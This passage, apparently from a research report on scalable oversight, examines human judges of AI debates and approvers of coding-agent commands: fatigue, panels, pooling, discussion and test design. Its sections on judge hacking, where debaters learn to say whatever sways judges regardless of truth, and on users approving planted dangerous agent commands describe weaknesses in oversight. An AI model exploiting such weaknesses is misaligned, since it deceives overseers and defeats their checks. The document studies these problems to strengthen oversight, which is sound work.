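Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, object that it is too easy to explain a trend as decision fatigue after seeing it. Researchers have counted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer operations and higher urgency ratings as signs of it. Andersson and colleagues therefore fixed their predictions and analysis before obtaining new data from a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses question each caller and rate how urgently the person needs care. They predicted that tired nurses would save effort by giving their own most common rating more often, and by giving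 higher ratings, which are the safe choice when a serious illness seems unlikely but possible.

The best comparison used the afternoon hours when shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took callers from the same queue in close to random order. A second comparison looked at calls just before and just after breaks. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

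In an earlier set of 203,100 calls, which the researchers used for planning, ratings changed over the course of the day. With a weaker design, this change could have been mistaken for decision fatigue, but it may have occurred because different kinds of patients call at different hours. When the researchers compared tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day, they found no effect.

The new data included 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, but the two comparisons used fewer than 15,000 of those calls. That was enough for a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as one from an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day. A much smaller effect could have gone undetected.

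Neither measure shows whether a rating was correct. A tired nurse who rated some callers too high and others too low could have the same average as a fresh one. The test is therefore strong evidence against a general drift towards easy or cautious answers, but weaker evidence against a loss of accuracy.

For now, there is little reason to expect a judge's verdicts to swing over a day the way the parole rulings seemed to. Smaller effects are still possible in particular jobs, and the forecasting result deserves a follow-up study that randomizes the order of the work.

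### Approving an agent's next command

People who supervise AI agents often decide much faster than a nurse or a parole judge. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before each action, which may mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

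Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each tester's coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was handing most approvals to an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad approval than a real user would. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when that command appeared, and testers who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach 50. The low overall rate is therefore more certain than the size of the decline.

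Tiredness may have little to do with that decline. As in the vigilance experiments, people may have learned how rare the targets are. If so, planting an occasional danger for them to find might help more than a rest. In the airport trial, screeners saw a fake threat in about one image in 45, and the software told them immediately whether they had caught it. They caught about 86% of the threats while spending less than four seconds on each image, so speed alone doesn't make a reviewer ineffective. The gap between their 86% and the testers' 13.6% has several causes, including the screeners' training and the difference between the two tasks.

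Users look harder at some things than at others, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposes but 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than safety. Even so, it seems better to ask a person to review one 20-step plan than 20 commands in a row, and to save separate requests for steps that can't be undone.

As people gain experience, they also stop asking to see every step. Anthropic's February 2026 report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

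Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. Testing whether people step in at the right moments requires planting mistakes and counting how many they catch, as in the experiment with the testers. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic, so a habit of intervening less has plenty of time to form.

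### Why trained staff hold up better than volunteers

Radiologists do worse over time in the laboratory too. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) re-analysed six experiments in which 8 to 22 participants examined 27 to 100 cases. Abnormalities were much more common in these cases than in ordinary practice. Since radiologists held up better at work, some of the difference must come from the conditions.

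At work, a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, and readers choose their own pace and breaks. The airport results suggest that pace matters a lot, because detection held steady until the screeners had to hurry.

Practice also helps. Rann and Almor (2025) point out in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* that learning can mask, delay or even counteract a decline in the early stages of a task. This applies most directly to beginners, who are still improving while they tire. A reader who examines 5,000 women's mammograms a year will learn little more in an afternoon, but may need less effort than a beginner for each one.

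Employers also select and check their staff. English readers need formal training and accreditation, and their centres compare their results with their colleagues'. Anyone who could not keep up would probably have left or moved to other duties, and so would not have been in the trial. The remaining readers know that someone could die if they miss something, while laboratory volunteers know that their mistakes will harm nobody.

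Variety is another likely reason, since each woman's mammogram looks different while the jumps of a clock hand all look the same. Airport screeners also mark suspicious items and later move to other positions at the checkpoint. None of the field studies varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

The Claude Code testers also had the command in front of them and could take their time, but most still approved it. Control over the pace is therefore not enough when people have little at stake and have seen only harmless cases. An organisation that hires debate judges by the hour from a crowdsourcing site shouldn't assume they will last as long as radiologists. It can recreate some of the radiologists' conditions through training, regular checks against known answers, and enough time for each case.

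The Swedish nurses' work is the closest precedent for a debate judge's day, because they also question someone for several minutes and then decide. In a shift of six to eight hours, they typically took 21 calls, half of them shorter than seven minutes, with about five minutes between calls. They had half an hour for lunch and one or two 15-minute breaks.

In three and a half hours, a judge could hear 21 ten-minute debates or about ten 20-minute ones. The nurses' ratings didn't shift measurably under this load, but nobody checked how many were correct, so it is a sensible starting point, not a proven limit. An organisation that raises the load should track how long its judges spend on each case, because the screeners and mammogram readers both sped up as they worked, even when they were still finding as much as before.

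## Adding judges instead of rounds

An organisation that has half an hour of judging time for a question can use one judge for the full half hour or three judges for ten minutes each. The longer session helps only if later rounds improve the verdict, which no experiment with human judges has yet shown. If judges tend to make mistakes in different debates, using three of them helps because two can outvote the one who is wrong.

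### The arithmetic of a majority

Let p be the chance that one judge is right. Suppose that the judges work separately, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two can be right in three ways, one for each judge who might be wrong, and each way has probability p² × (1 − p). So the chance that the majority is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

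Single judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time. At that accuracy, the first term is 59.3% and the second is 33.9%, for a total of about 93%. The table shows the same calculation for other accuracies, including those of single judges in the other debate experiments (58%, 70% and 88%).

| One judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 41% |
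| 58% | 62% | 65% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 88% | 96% | 99% |

Judges who are barely better than chance gain little from company, and judges who are worse than chance do more harm together than alone.

The third judge is often unnecessary. If the first two agree, the third can't change the result, and two independent judges at 84% accuracy disagree 27% of the time. Calling in the third only when they disagree gives the same 93% accuracy with an average of 2.27 judges, or about 23 minutes instead of 30.

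A panel can also be worse than its best member. If one judge is right 95% of the time and the other two 75%, their majority is right only 92% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) reports something similar for AI judges that marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, at three times the cost. An organisation that knows who its best judge is may do better using that person alone.

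If the verdicts are training data, the half hour could also go to three different questions with one verdict on each, which yields three times as many labels but with more errors in them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as open the closely related question of whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth the training data lost. It also lists pooling, confidence weighting and discussion among raters.

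### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges who read the same transcript will sometimes make the same mistake. Suppose that in 8% of debates the honest side argues so badly that every judge picks the wrong answer. To average 84% overall, a judge must be right in 91.3% of the remaining debates. If the judges err independently in those, a majority of three is right in 97.9% of them, or 90% of all debates. The panel gains six points over a single judge, instead of the nine it would gain if all errors were independent, and even a hundred judges couldn't exceed 92%.

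*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right. On those questions, adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely.

The paper also gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. The vote shares of n judges are only as steady as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent judges, where γ is the correlation between two judges' votes. γ is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if the judges always vote alike. Three judges with a correlation of 0.3 count as just under two independent judges, and a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten.

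AI judges are much more alike than that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they are unanimous. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

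### Pooling the verdicts of real judges

People may share fewer errors. In their final test, Khan and colleagues collected four to eight verdicts on each question under each protocol and combined them in four ways. They took the most confident judge's answer, took the majority answer, added up the confidence behind each answer, or squared the confidences before adding them, which gives confident judges even more weight. All four methods raised accuracy, and the two weighted ones worked best, raising debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

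Weighting votes by confidence matters when an unsure majority faces a confident minority. Suppose two judges favour answer A with credences of 55% and 60%, while a third is 95% sure of B. A majority vote picks A, but averaging the credences picks B, at 60%. Averaging helps if confident judges are right more often, as they were in these debates. If they aren't, one judge who has fallen for a trick can overrule two who are less sure.

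The pooled results come close to the 99% that five independent judges would reach if each were right 88% of the time. But Khan and colleagues chose questions that careful readers of the story had all answered correctly, which removed many questions that would have misled everyone. The study also had only 47 questions, so the gap between 95% and 98% is one or two questions.

The pooled judges had not all seen the same exchange, because in interactive debates each judge's questions changed what the debaters wrote next. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or made up for debates in which the honest debater argued poorly. If it was the second, an organisation should hold a separate debate for each judge, which takes no more human time than showing them all the same transcript.

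Pooling raised accuracy in consultancy too, though not to the level of debate, and part of that gain would probably disappear in practice. Khan and colleagues randomly assigned the consultant's answer for each session, so a pool could mix judges who had heard the case for one answer with judges who had heard the case for the other. A real AI system defending a wrong answer would defend it to every judge.

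Six verdicts take about 55 minutes of human time, about as long as a judge in OpenAI's free-form physics debates spent on one verdict. The questions and rules differed too much for a fair comparison. A direct test would compare single judges who each get an hour with panels of six judges who split an hour.

Carro and colleagues also tested pooling in 2026 by sorting 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate and voted without seeing one another's answers. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Under a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

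Those increases measure the effect of the debate on a group. The effect of grouping is the difference between groups and individuals after the debate, when about 59% of individuals were right across the three experiments that supplied the judges. Pooling therefore added perhaps four points with a plain majority and seven with weighting, a difference of two groups. With only 72 groups, either gain could be chance. The formula gives 63% for three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time, so a small gain is expected.

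High agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if nobody outside the panel knows the answer. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), pairs of people evaluating the work of AI agents disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of items, and a majority vote of three cut the error rate to 6%. But the study measured error against a consensus evaluation, so a mistake in the consensus would have counted as correct.

### Letting the panel talk

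Discussion might let judges tell each other what they noticed. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate, vote, and then enter a chat room with one to three other judges. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. The judges did not have to reach a consensus.

Accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In a second version, 105 people each talked with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and confidence again rose by five points.

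A few minutes of discussion took up people's time and made them more confident but not more accurate. An organisation that wants its judges to talk should record their votes and confidence beforehand and base any weighting on those, because confidence after a discussion partly reflects having talked with others.

A correct judge who is outnumbered may also switch to the majority's answer. Carro and colleagues analysed this only in AI panels, where they could control which judges started with a false belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

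Judges who were alone with the right answer abandoned it more often (26% of the time) than judges who were alone with the wrong one (18%). Panels made up of different models and personas showed the opposite pattern, though clearly only in panels of seven. In those, correct minorities gave way 11% of the time and mistaken ones 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

Human panels might resemble the mixed ones, since people differ in background and knowledge, but the human results don't show who was in the minority. Researchers could easily find out by recording every vote before and after the discussion. Until then, having judges vote separately is the safer way to protect a judge who has seen what the others missed.

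### Handing over midway

A fresh judge can also take over partway through a long session. This limits each person's hours, but the session still ends in a single verdict, so there are no other judges to outvote a mistake that the first judge passes on. This approach seems untested in debate experiments.

Each judge who joins partway through needs time to catch up. Suppose four judges each handle a quarter of a 12,000-word exchange, and each newcomer reads everything so far. Together they read 30,000 words, which takes about two hours, while a single judge could read the whole exchange in 50 minutes. If each newcomer reads a 300-word summary instead of the earlier text, the total drops to 12,900 words.

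Programmers have played a game that divides a hard puzzle among players, each of whom works on it for ten minutes and leaves notes for the next. One player made the most progress when the notes named a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other puzzles had ten pages of notes on past attempts but no next step, and a few times just reading them took the full ten minutes. Ought's film-review experiment needed no handovers because each judge saw only one step of an argument.

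A summary contains what its writer thought important. After the first round of the debate about Pashkov, the judge would have wrongly written that the honest debater hadn't mentioned any arms. In the long consultancy on the same question, no summary would have included the line about the invoice, because nobody had seen that it mattered.

A summary of the arguments can also leave out how the debaters behaved. Michael and colleagues found that judges usually decided firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though the instructions didn't tell them to penalise lies heavily. A judge who takes over without hearing about the lie will trust that debater as much as the other.

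The outgoing judge should probably write the handover note, since a debater would slant it and a language model might share the expert's blind spots. The note should list the questions still open, any answer that changed and any quotation that proved false, with the round in which each occurred. It should leave out the judge's credence, which would anchor the successor. Both debaters should be able to correct the note, and the full transcript should stay available.

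At shift changes, many hospitals have the person taking over a patient repeat back the main points. A new judge could do the same by restating the dispute to both debaters before the next round. This would immediately expose a misunderstanding like the one about the arms. In a consultancy, only the consultant could correct the new judge, so the outgoing judge should stay for the restatement.

None of this is worth the trouble for a three-round debate. A new judge can read the whole exchange in a few minutes and give an independent verdict, which is more useful than continuing another judge's work.

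### Mistakes that more judges can't fix

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) lists limited attention and biased judgement as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Adding judges helps more with attention than with bias, because judges' attention lapses at different moments, but they can all share the same bias.

In the groups that Carro and colleagues formed, some people began the debate with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a working quantum computer. After the debate, weighted voting was right 44% of the time in groups where most members had begun with a false belief, and 86% of the time where most had begun with a true one. An organisation can ask candidates for their views beforehand and avoid filling a panel with people who share the same view.

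In Khan and colleagues' final test, the honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 8% of debates. Pooling reduced errors to between 2% and 5%, so some of these failures must have been specific to one judge or one debate. But if the decisive quotation is missing from the transcript that every judge reads, additional judges can only guess. A new debate with the same answers, or another round in which the honest debater can search again, gives that debater another chance to quote it.

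The hardest case is judge hacking, in which a debater learns to say whatever sways its judges, whether or not it is true. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* calls this the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict the debaters. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

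Using a panel of judges instead of one changes which tricks training rewards. If each judge is fooled independently, a trick that works on 30% of judges fools a majority of a three-judge panel only 22% of the time, while one that works on 60% does so 65% of the time. Training against a panel would therefore steer a debater away from the quirks of individual judges and towards weaknesses that most people share. Diverse judges help to the extent that they share fewer weaknesses.

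Carro and colleagues' results can't show how well this works, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and weren't trained against the panel. A proper test would train debaters to beat the jury, then check their winning arguments on questions with known answers. Judges who weren't involved in the training should also judge the same debates, since a trick that works on them too exploits a general weakness that changing the panel won't remove.

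## Setting a length and testing it on real judges

Nobody has yet found the best length for a debate with a human judge, so an organisation running one has to choose a sensible length and then test it. The choice starts with the evidence a judge needs to decide, because that determines the number of rounds, the length of a session and how many sessions fit into a day.

### From evidence to a timetable

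In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the questions are about a story that the debaters have read and the judge hasn't. If a judge usually needs four passages to decide such a question (each side's best quotation and the text around each one), and each debater presents one passage per round, showing them all takes two rounds. A third round lets both sides argue about what they have shown. For other kinds of question, an organisation could go through ten old cases and list what a judge would have needed to see to decide each one correctly.

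Two debaters together write about 230 words per round, which take about a minute to read. If thinking, writing a question and recording a credence take another three minutes, each round lasts four minutes. This estimate is slightly cautious, because the three-round sessions in earlier experiments took nine to 11 minutes.

The minimum should be two rounds, so that each side can answer the other's opening. A cap of five rounds is about two standard deviations above the human debate average of 2.7, so few sessions should reach it. With that cap, the longest session has 1,150 words and lasts 20 minutes, after which the judge takes a five-minute break. Twenty minutes is a cautious starting point for judges nobody has tested, not a known limit of human attention. Airport screeners kept up their performance for longer.

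Booking 25 minutes for every session makes sense, even though an average debate would take only 11. This leaves time for a judge who needs all five rounds, and rushing harmed screeners more than long hours did. Eight sessions then fit into three and a half hours.

The last planning decision is whether one judge is enough. A compromise that saves judges' time is to send only the doubtful cases to a second judge. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in about 65% of cases, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If a second judge hears the other 35%, eight slots cover about six questions.

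The table shows how the timetable changes for harder material.

| | Ordinary case | Ten-minute rounds | Twelve rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rounds | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Judging time | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Time including breaks within the session | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Sessions in three and a half hours | 8 | 3 | 3 |

A round might take ten minutes if the judge has to follow a contract or a piece of code. The judge should then rest after every second round, but never during a round, so that no break separates a claim from its reply. Testing should also measure how the judge uses the ten minutes. If the judge spends six of them checking citations, software that checks citations would help more than a lower cap.

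If a case seems to need twelve rounds, the debaters may just be unfocused, and they should first try to narrow the dispute. If the case really involves a lot of evidence, they can give longer speeches instead of adding rounds. Four rounds of 690 words contain as much text as twelve rounds of 230, but take about 24 minutes instead of 48 because the judge stops to think and write only four times. However, each side gets fewer chances to reply. Splitting the case into three questions is riskier. If the final answer depends on all three and each verdict has an independent 84% chance of being right, all three will be right only 59% of the time.

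### Why past sessions can't show the best length

After a few months, the organisation will have records of short and long sessions. Comparing their accuracy is misleading if judges chose when to stop, because they go on longer when a question is hard.

Suppose that 70 of 100 questions are easy, and judges settle them in two rounds with 90% accuracy. On the other 30, they would be right only 50% of the time after two rounds, so they continue to five and reach 65%. The extra rounds add 15 points on the hard questions and raise overall accuracy from 78% to 82.5%. But the records show 90% accuracy at two rounds and 65% at five, as if the extra rounds had lowered accuracy by 25 points.

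Missing sessions can distort the comparison too. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) followed a panel of AI judges through several rounds of discussion. The number of usable cases fell from 600 to 291 because software could not read some of the judges' replies. The cases that dropped out were about eight times as likely as the rest to have been closely contested at the start. Comparing the full first batch with the cases that remained in the next round would have overstated how much disagreement fell by about 13 points. Human judges may also give up on the hardest debates, so an abandoned session should stay in the results as one without a correct verdict.

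Giving every judge the cases in the same order also makes it hard to separate fatigue from case difficulty. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants reviewed fixes for four software vulnerabilities in a fixed order, taking 68 minutes on average. The experiment's main comparisons were balanced across the four vulnerabilities, so the order didn't bias them. But if reviewers had done worse on the last vulnerability, nobody could have told whether they were tired or the vulnerability was harder.

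### Assigning lengths at random

Many experiments use one fixed length. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses debates of five turns. Testing the effect of length requires assigning several lengths at random.

The simplest way to test length in debate is to have the debaters produce eight rounds on each of several questions with known answers, then show different judges the first two rounds, the first four or all eight. Judges can't ask questions when they read a finished transcript, but this should make little difference, because Khan and colleagues' human judges did equally well whether or not they could ask them. Consultancy depends on the judge's questions, so it needs live sessions.

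During the test, judges should complete all their assigned rounds. If they could leave earlier, most would stop before the fourth round, so caps of four and eight rounds would give nearly the same accuracy even if the later rounds made judgments worse.

A block with one session of each length takes 8 + 16 + 32 = 56 minutes. Twelve judges could each do three blocks a day for eight days, at the start, middle and end of the shift, with ordinary work in between. The order of the lengths within a block and the order of the questions are random. With 72 questions, each judge sees every question once, and every question gets four verdicts at each length. Khan and colleagues used a similar rotation, called a Latin square, to vary which judge saw which question under which protocol.

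The 32-minute sessions are longer than the plan allows because the test has to exceed the limit to show whether the limit matters. Some judges should start their shifts later than others, so that some are fresh while others are finishing. Otherwise, shifts would always end late in the day, and the time of day could explain a drop in accuracy.

The test should use the people who will do the actual judging, because in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* the value of an extra turn depended on how strong the judge was. A length that suits the researchers' colleagues may not suit the people the organisation hires.

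Software should record how long the judge spends on each round. In half the sessions, chosen at random, judges should give a credence after every round, and in the other half only at the end. Judges may need training first. Khan and colleagues showed trainees a score designed to reward honest confidence, but many concluded that they should always claim to be as sure as possible. The researchers replaced the score with an hour or two of a calibration game. They also gave no feedback after the training phase, which makes sense here too, since continued learning may hide a decline from tiredness.

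### How many sessions a test needs

The number of sessions needed at each length depends on the smallest drop in accuracy worth detecting. For two accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when length makes no difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. Detecting a fall from 84% to 74% takes about 256 sessions at each length, and a fall from 84% to 79% takes about 940.

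The twelve-judge design produces 288 sessions at each length and in each part of the shift. That is slightly more than needed to detect a ten-point effect, so the same sessions can test for effects of both length and tiredness. They take about 270 hours of judging, which would cost about $9,400 at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid. A test for a five-point fall would take about 880 hours, close to the roughly one thousand that Khan and colleagues needed for all their experiments.

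The next table shows what a test could detect if it were the same size as earlier experiments. None of these experiments compared lengths in this way, so the last column assumes two groups of the size shown and a starting accuracy of 84%.

| Experiment | Sessions in one group | Smallest fall detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | 92 | 17 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debates | 154 | 13 points |
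| Khan and colleagues, final test | About 240 | 10 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448 | 7 points |

It matters that each judge works at all three lengths because judges differ in skill. In an analysis by Michael and colleagues, they varied enough that, if average accuracy is 84%, a fairly good judge would score about 89% and a fairly weak one about 77%. If each judge worked at only one length, a few good judges in one group could look like an effect of length. With 72 sessions per judge, the test would then need nearly three times as many sessions.

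The organisation should choose its main comparison in advance, such as two rounds against eight. Checking all three pairs of lengths equally strictly would take about 340 sessions at each length. Finding out whether long sessions do extra harm to tired judges takes even more, roughly four times as many sessions as detecting a simple effect of the same size.

The eight-round sessions with a credence after every round allow a comparison that takes less judging time, because each judge's view after two rounds can be compared with the same judge's final verdict. If 10% of judges go from right to wrong between those two points and 5% go from wrong to right, about 470 sessions, taking 250 hours in total, would be enough to detect the five-point fall in accuracy. However, judges who have stated a view may defend it, which would hide some of the fall.

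### Seeded cases in everyday work

A test covers only a few weeks, but the organisation can keep measuring judges afterwards by mixing seeded cases, whose answers it knows, into the real work. More seeded cases give a better measure of each judge but leave less time for real ones. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this tradeoff in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, for people estimating quantities such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives their rule of thumb: the number of seeded questions should be the square root of the number of answers a person provides. A judge with 100 cases would get 10 seeded ones, and one with 400 would get 20.

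That rule is for weighting people's answers, and ten cases are too few to measure one judge's accuracy precisely. A judge whose true accuracy is 84% can easily score anywhere from 70% to 100% on ten cases. Ten cases are enough to notice a judge who guesses, but not one whose accuracy has fallen by ten points. Results pooled across judges are more useful. If 26 judges each hear ten seeded cases before a change of schedule and ten after it, the organisation has 260 results from each period, enough to detect a ten-point fall.

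*CDAS* (2012), which describes a crowdsourcing system, also put a fixed share of questions with known answers into each batch, and found that even a low share gave acceptable estimates of workers' accuracy. It found that workers' approval rates, the share of their past answers that employers had accepted, did not match their accuracy. An organisation that hires judges through a crowdsourcing site should therefore measure their accuracy itself.

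Seeded cases work only if judges can't recognise them. Workers notice and flag known questions when a small pool keeps repeating, so the organisation needs a steady supply of new ones. Many countries require airports to insert fake threats into X-ray images, but Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some look unrealistic. For debates, the same debaters should argue seeded and real cases under the same rules. The organisation can then ask a few judges to guess which cases were seeded. If they do better than chance, scores on the seeded cases probably overstate how well judges perform on real ones.

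The share of faulty cases also affects how people judge. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which targets appeared in, for example, 2% or 50% of images. When targets were rare, people reported fewer of them, raised fewer false alarms and decided more quickly that nothing was there. So if an AI system is wrong 1% of the time and seeding raises the share of wrong answers to 10%, judges will probably catch more errors. The organisation could keep this benefit by seeding at that rate permanently. But if it seeds heavily only during the test, the test will overstate how well its judges normally perform.

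### Catching careless judges

Some judges will pay little attention from the start. Careless people typically make up 8% to 12% of survey samples, according to *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026). In that study's own survey, 126 of 1,112 students failed to follow an instruction to tick "Neutral". Carelessness also comes and goes, and it increases in long questionnaires, so a judge who passes an early check may not still be reading an hour later.

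*Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 ways of detecting careless answers in five experiments. The most dependable measures checked whether people answered similar questions consistently. In the last experiment, some people answered a questionnaire carelessly throughout and others for only a third of it. Given one careless and one careful set of answers, average response time correctly identified the careless one 92% of the time in the first group, but only 68% of the time in the second. For the best consistency measure, the figures were 93% and 81%. The researchers advise against relying on long runs of identical answers as a sign of carelessness.

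A debate judge answers too few questions for these exact measures, but the organisation can check whether the written explanation supports the chosen answer. Khan and colleagues found that in 4% of the failed debates in their final test, the judge had meant to choose the other answer. As a second check, software can record reading time for each round, because an average over the whole session can hide a skipped speech. A judge who finishes a 230-word round in under 30 seconds is either reading at almost twice the usual speed or not reading all of it.

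The organisation should not use these checks to exclude sessions from the test of length. If eight rounds bore judges so much that they start skipping, excluding those sessions removes the effect the test is meant to measure. The organisation can screen judges before it assigns the lengths, but should then count every session.

### Finding the cause of a decline

Once the results are in, the pattern of errors points to a cause.

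| What the test shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls late in the shift, even in two-round sessions | Tiredness | Fewer sessions an hour, more breaks or shorter shifts |
| Judges reject fewer wrong answers late in the shift, but also fewer right ones | A stricter criterion | More seeded errors, or a higher penalty for misses |
| Accuracy falls in longer sessions, even at the start of the shift | Persuasion over rounds, or losing track | A lower cap, or help with checking and remembering claims |
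| Judges keep their first favourite even when strong evidence against it comes later | Early commitment | A later first credence, and opening statements in random order |

If judges are tired, their accuracy should fall in short sessions too and recover after a break. Faster reading late in the shift is not enough to show tiredness, since mammogram readers sped up without finding significantly fewer cancers. If only the long sessions get worse late in the day, the organisation can schedule its longest cases first.

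A stricter criterion matters when the judge reviews an AI system's answer, as in consultancy. Rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. If hits and false alarms both fall over a shift, the judge has probably adopted a stricter criterion for rejecting answers. If hits fall and false alarms rise, the judge has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

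The test therefore needs right answers as well as wrong ones. Some of the right answers should look suspicious because, as Skinner and Giesbrecht point out, nobody can tell a stricter judge from a less sensitive one if false alarms start near zero. Detecting a fall in false alarms from 10% to 5% takes about 430 right answers in each part of the shift, so the 72-question test could provide only weak evidence of this cause.

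If longer sessions produce worse verdicts even with fresh judges, the judges' credences show when they go wrong. A judge might be 80% sure of the right answer after two rounds and 70% sure of the wrong one after eight. To find out why, the organisation can ask judges after the verdict what the best evidence in the first round was. If they remember it but no longer believe it, the later speeches probably persuaded them, and the organisation should read those speeches. A false claim that nobody answered is a reason to find a better opponent or add a way to check facts, while mere repetition is a reason to lower the cap. Judges who can't remember the evidence have lost track, and a running list of the main claims might help them more.

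Early commitment is harder to detect, because accuracy may be the same at every length. Equal accuracy could also mean that the later rounds contained nothing new, so the debates to examine are those where the decisive evidence first appeared in round three or later. If judges who gave a credence every round stuck to a wrong answer more often than those who gave one only at the end, stating a view early is probably part of the problem. If both groups stuck to wrong answers equally often, the opening statements are a likelier cause, and the organisation can then compare judges who read the same two openings in opposite orders.

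The test may also find no difference between lengths, but with 288 sessions at each length, a fall of up to about nine points could still go unnoticed. If that risk is acceptable, the shorter length is better because it saves time. If the organisation changes something, it should change one thing at a time and retest with new questions, because its judges will have seen all 72 old ones.
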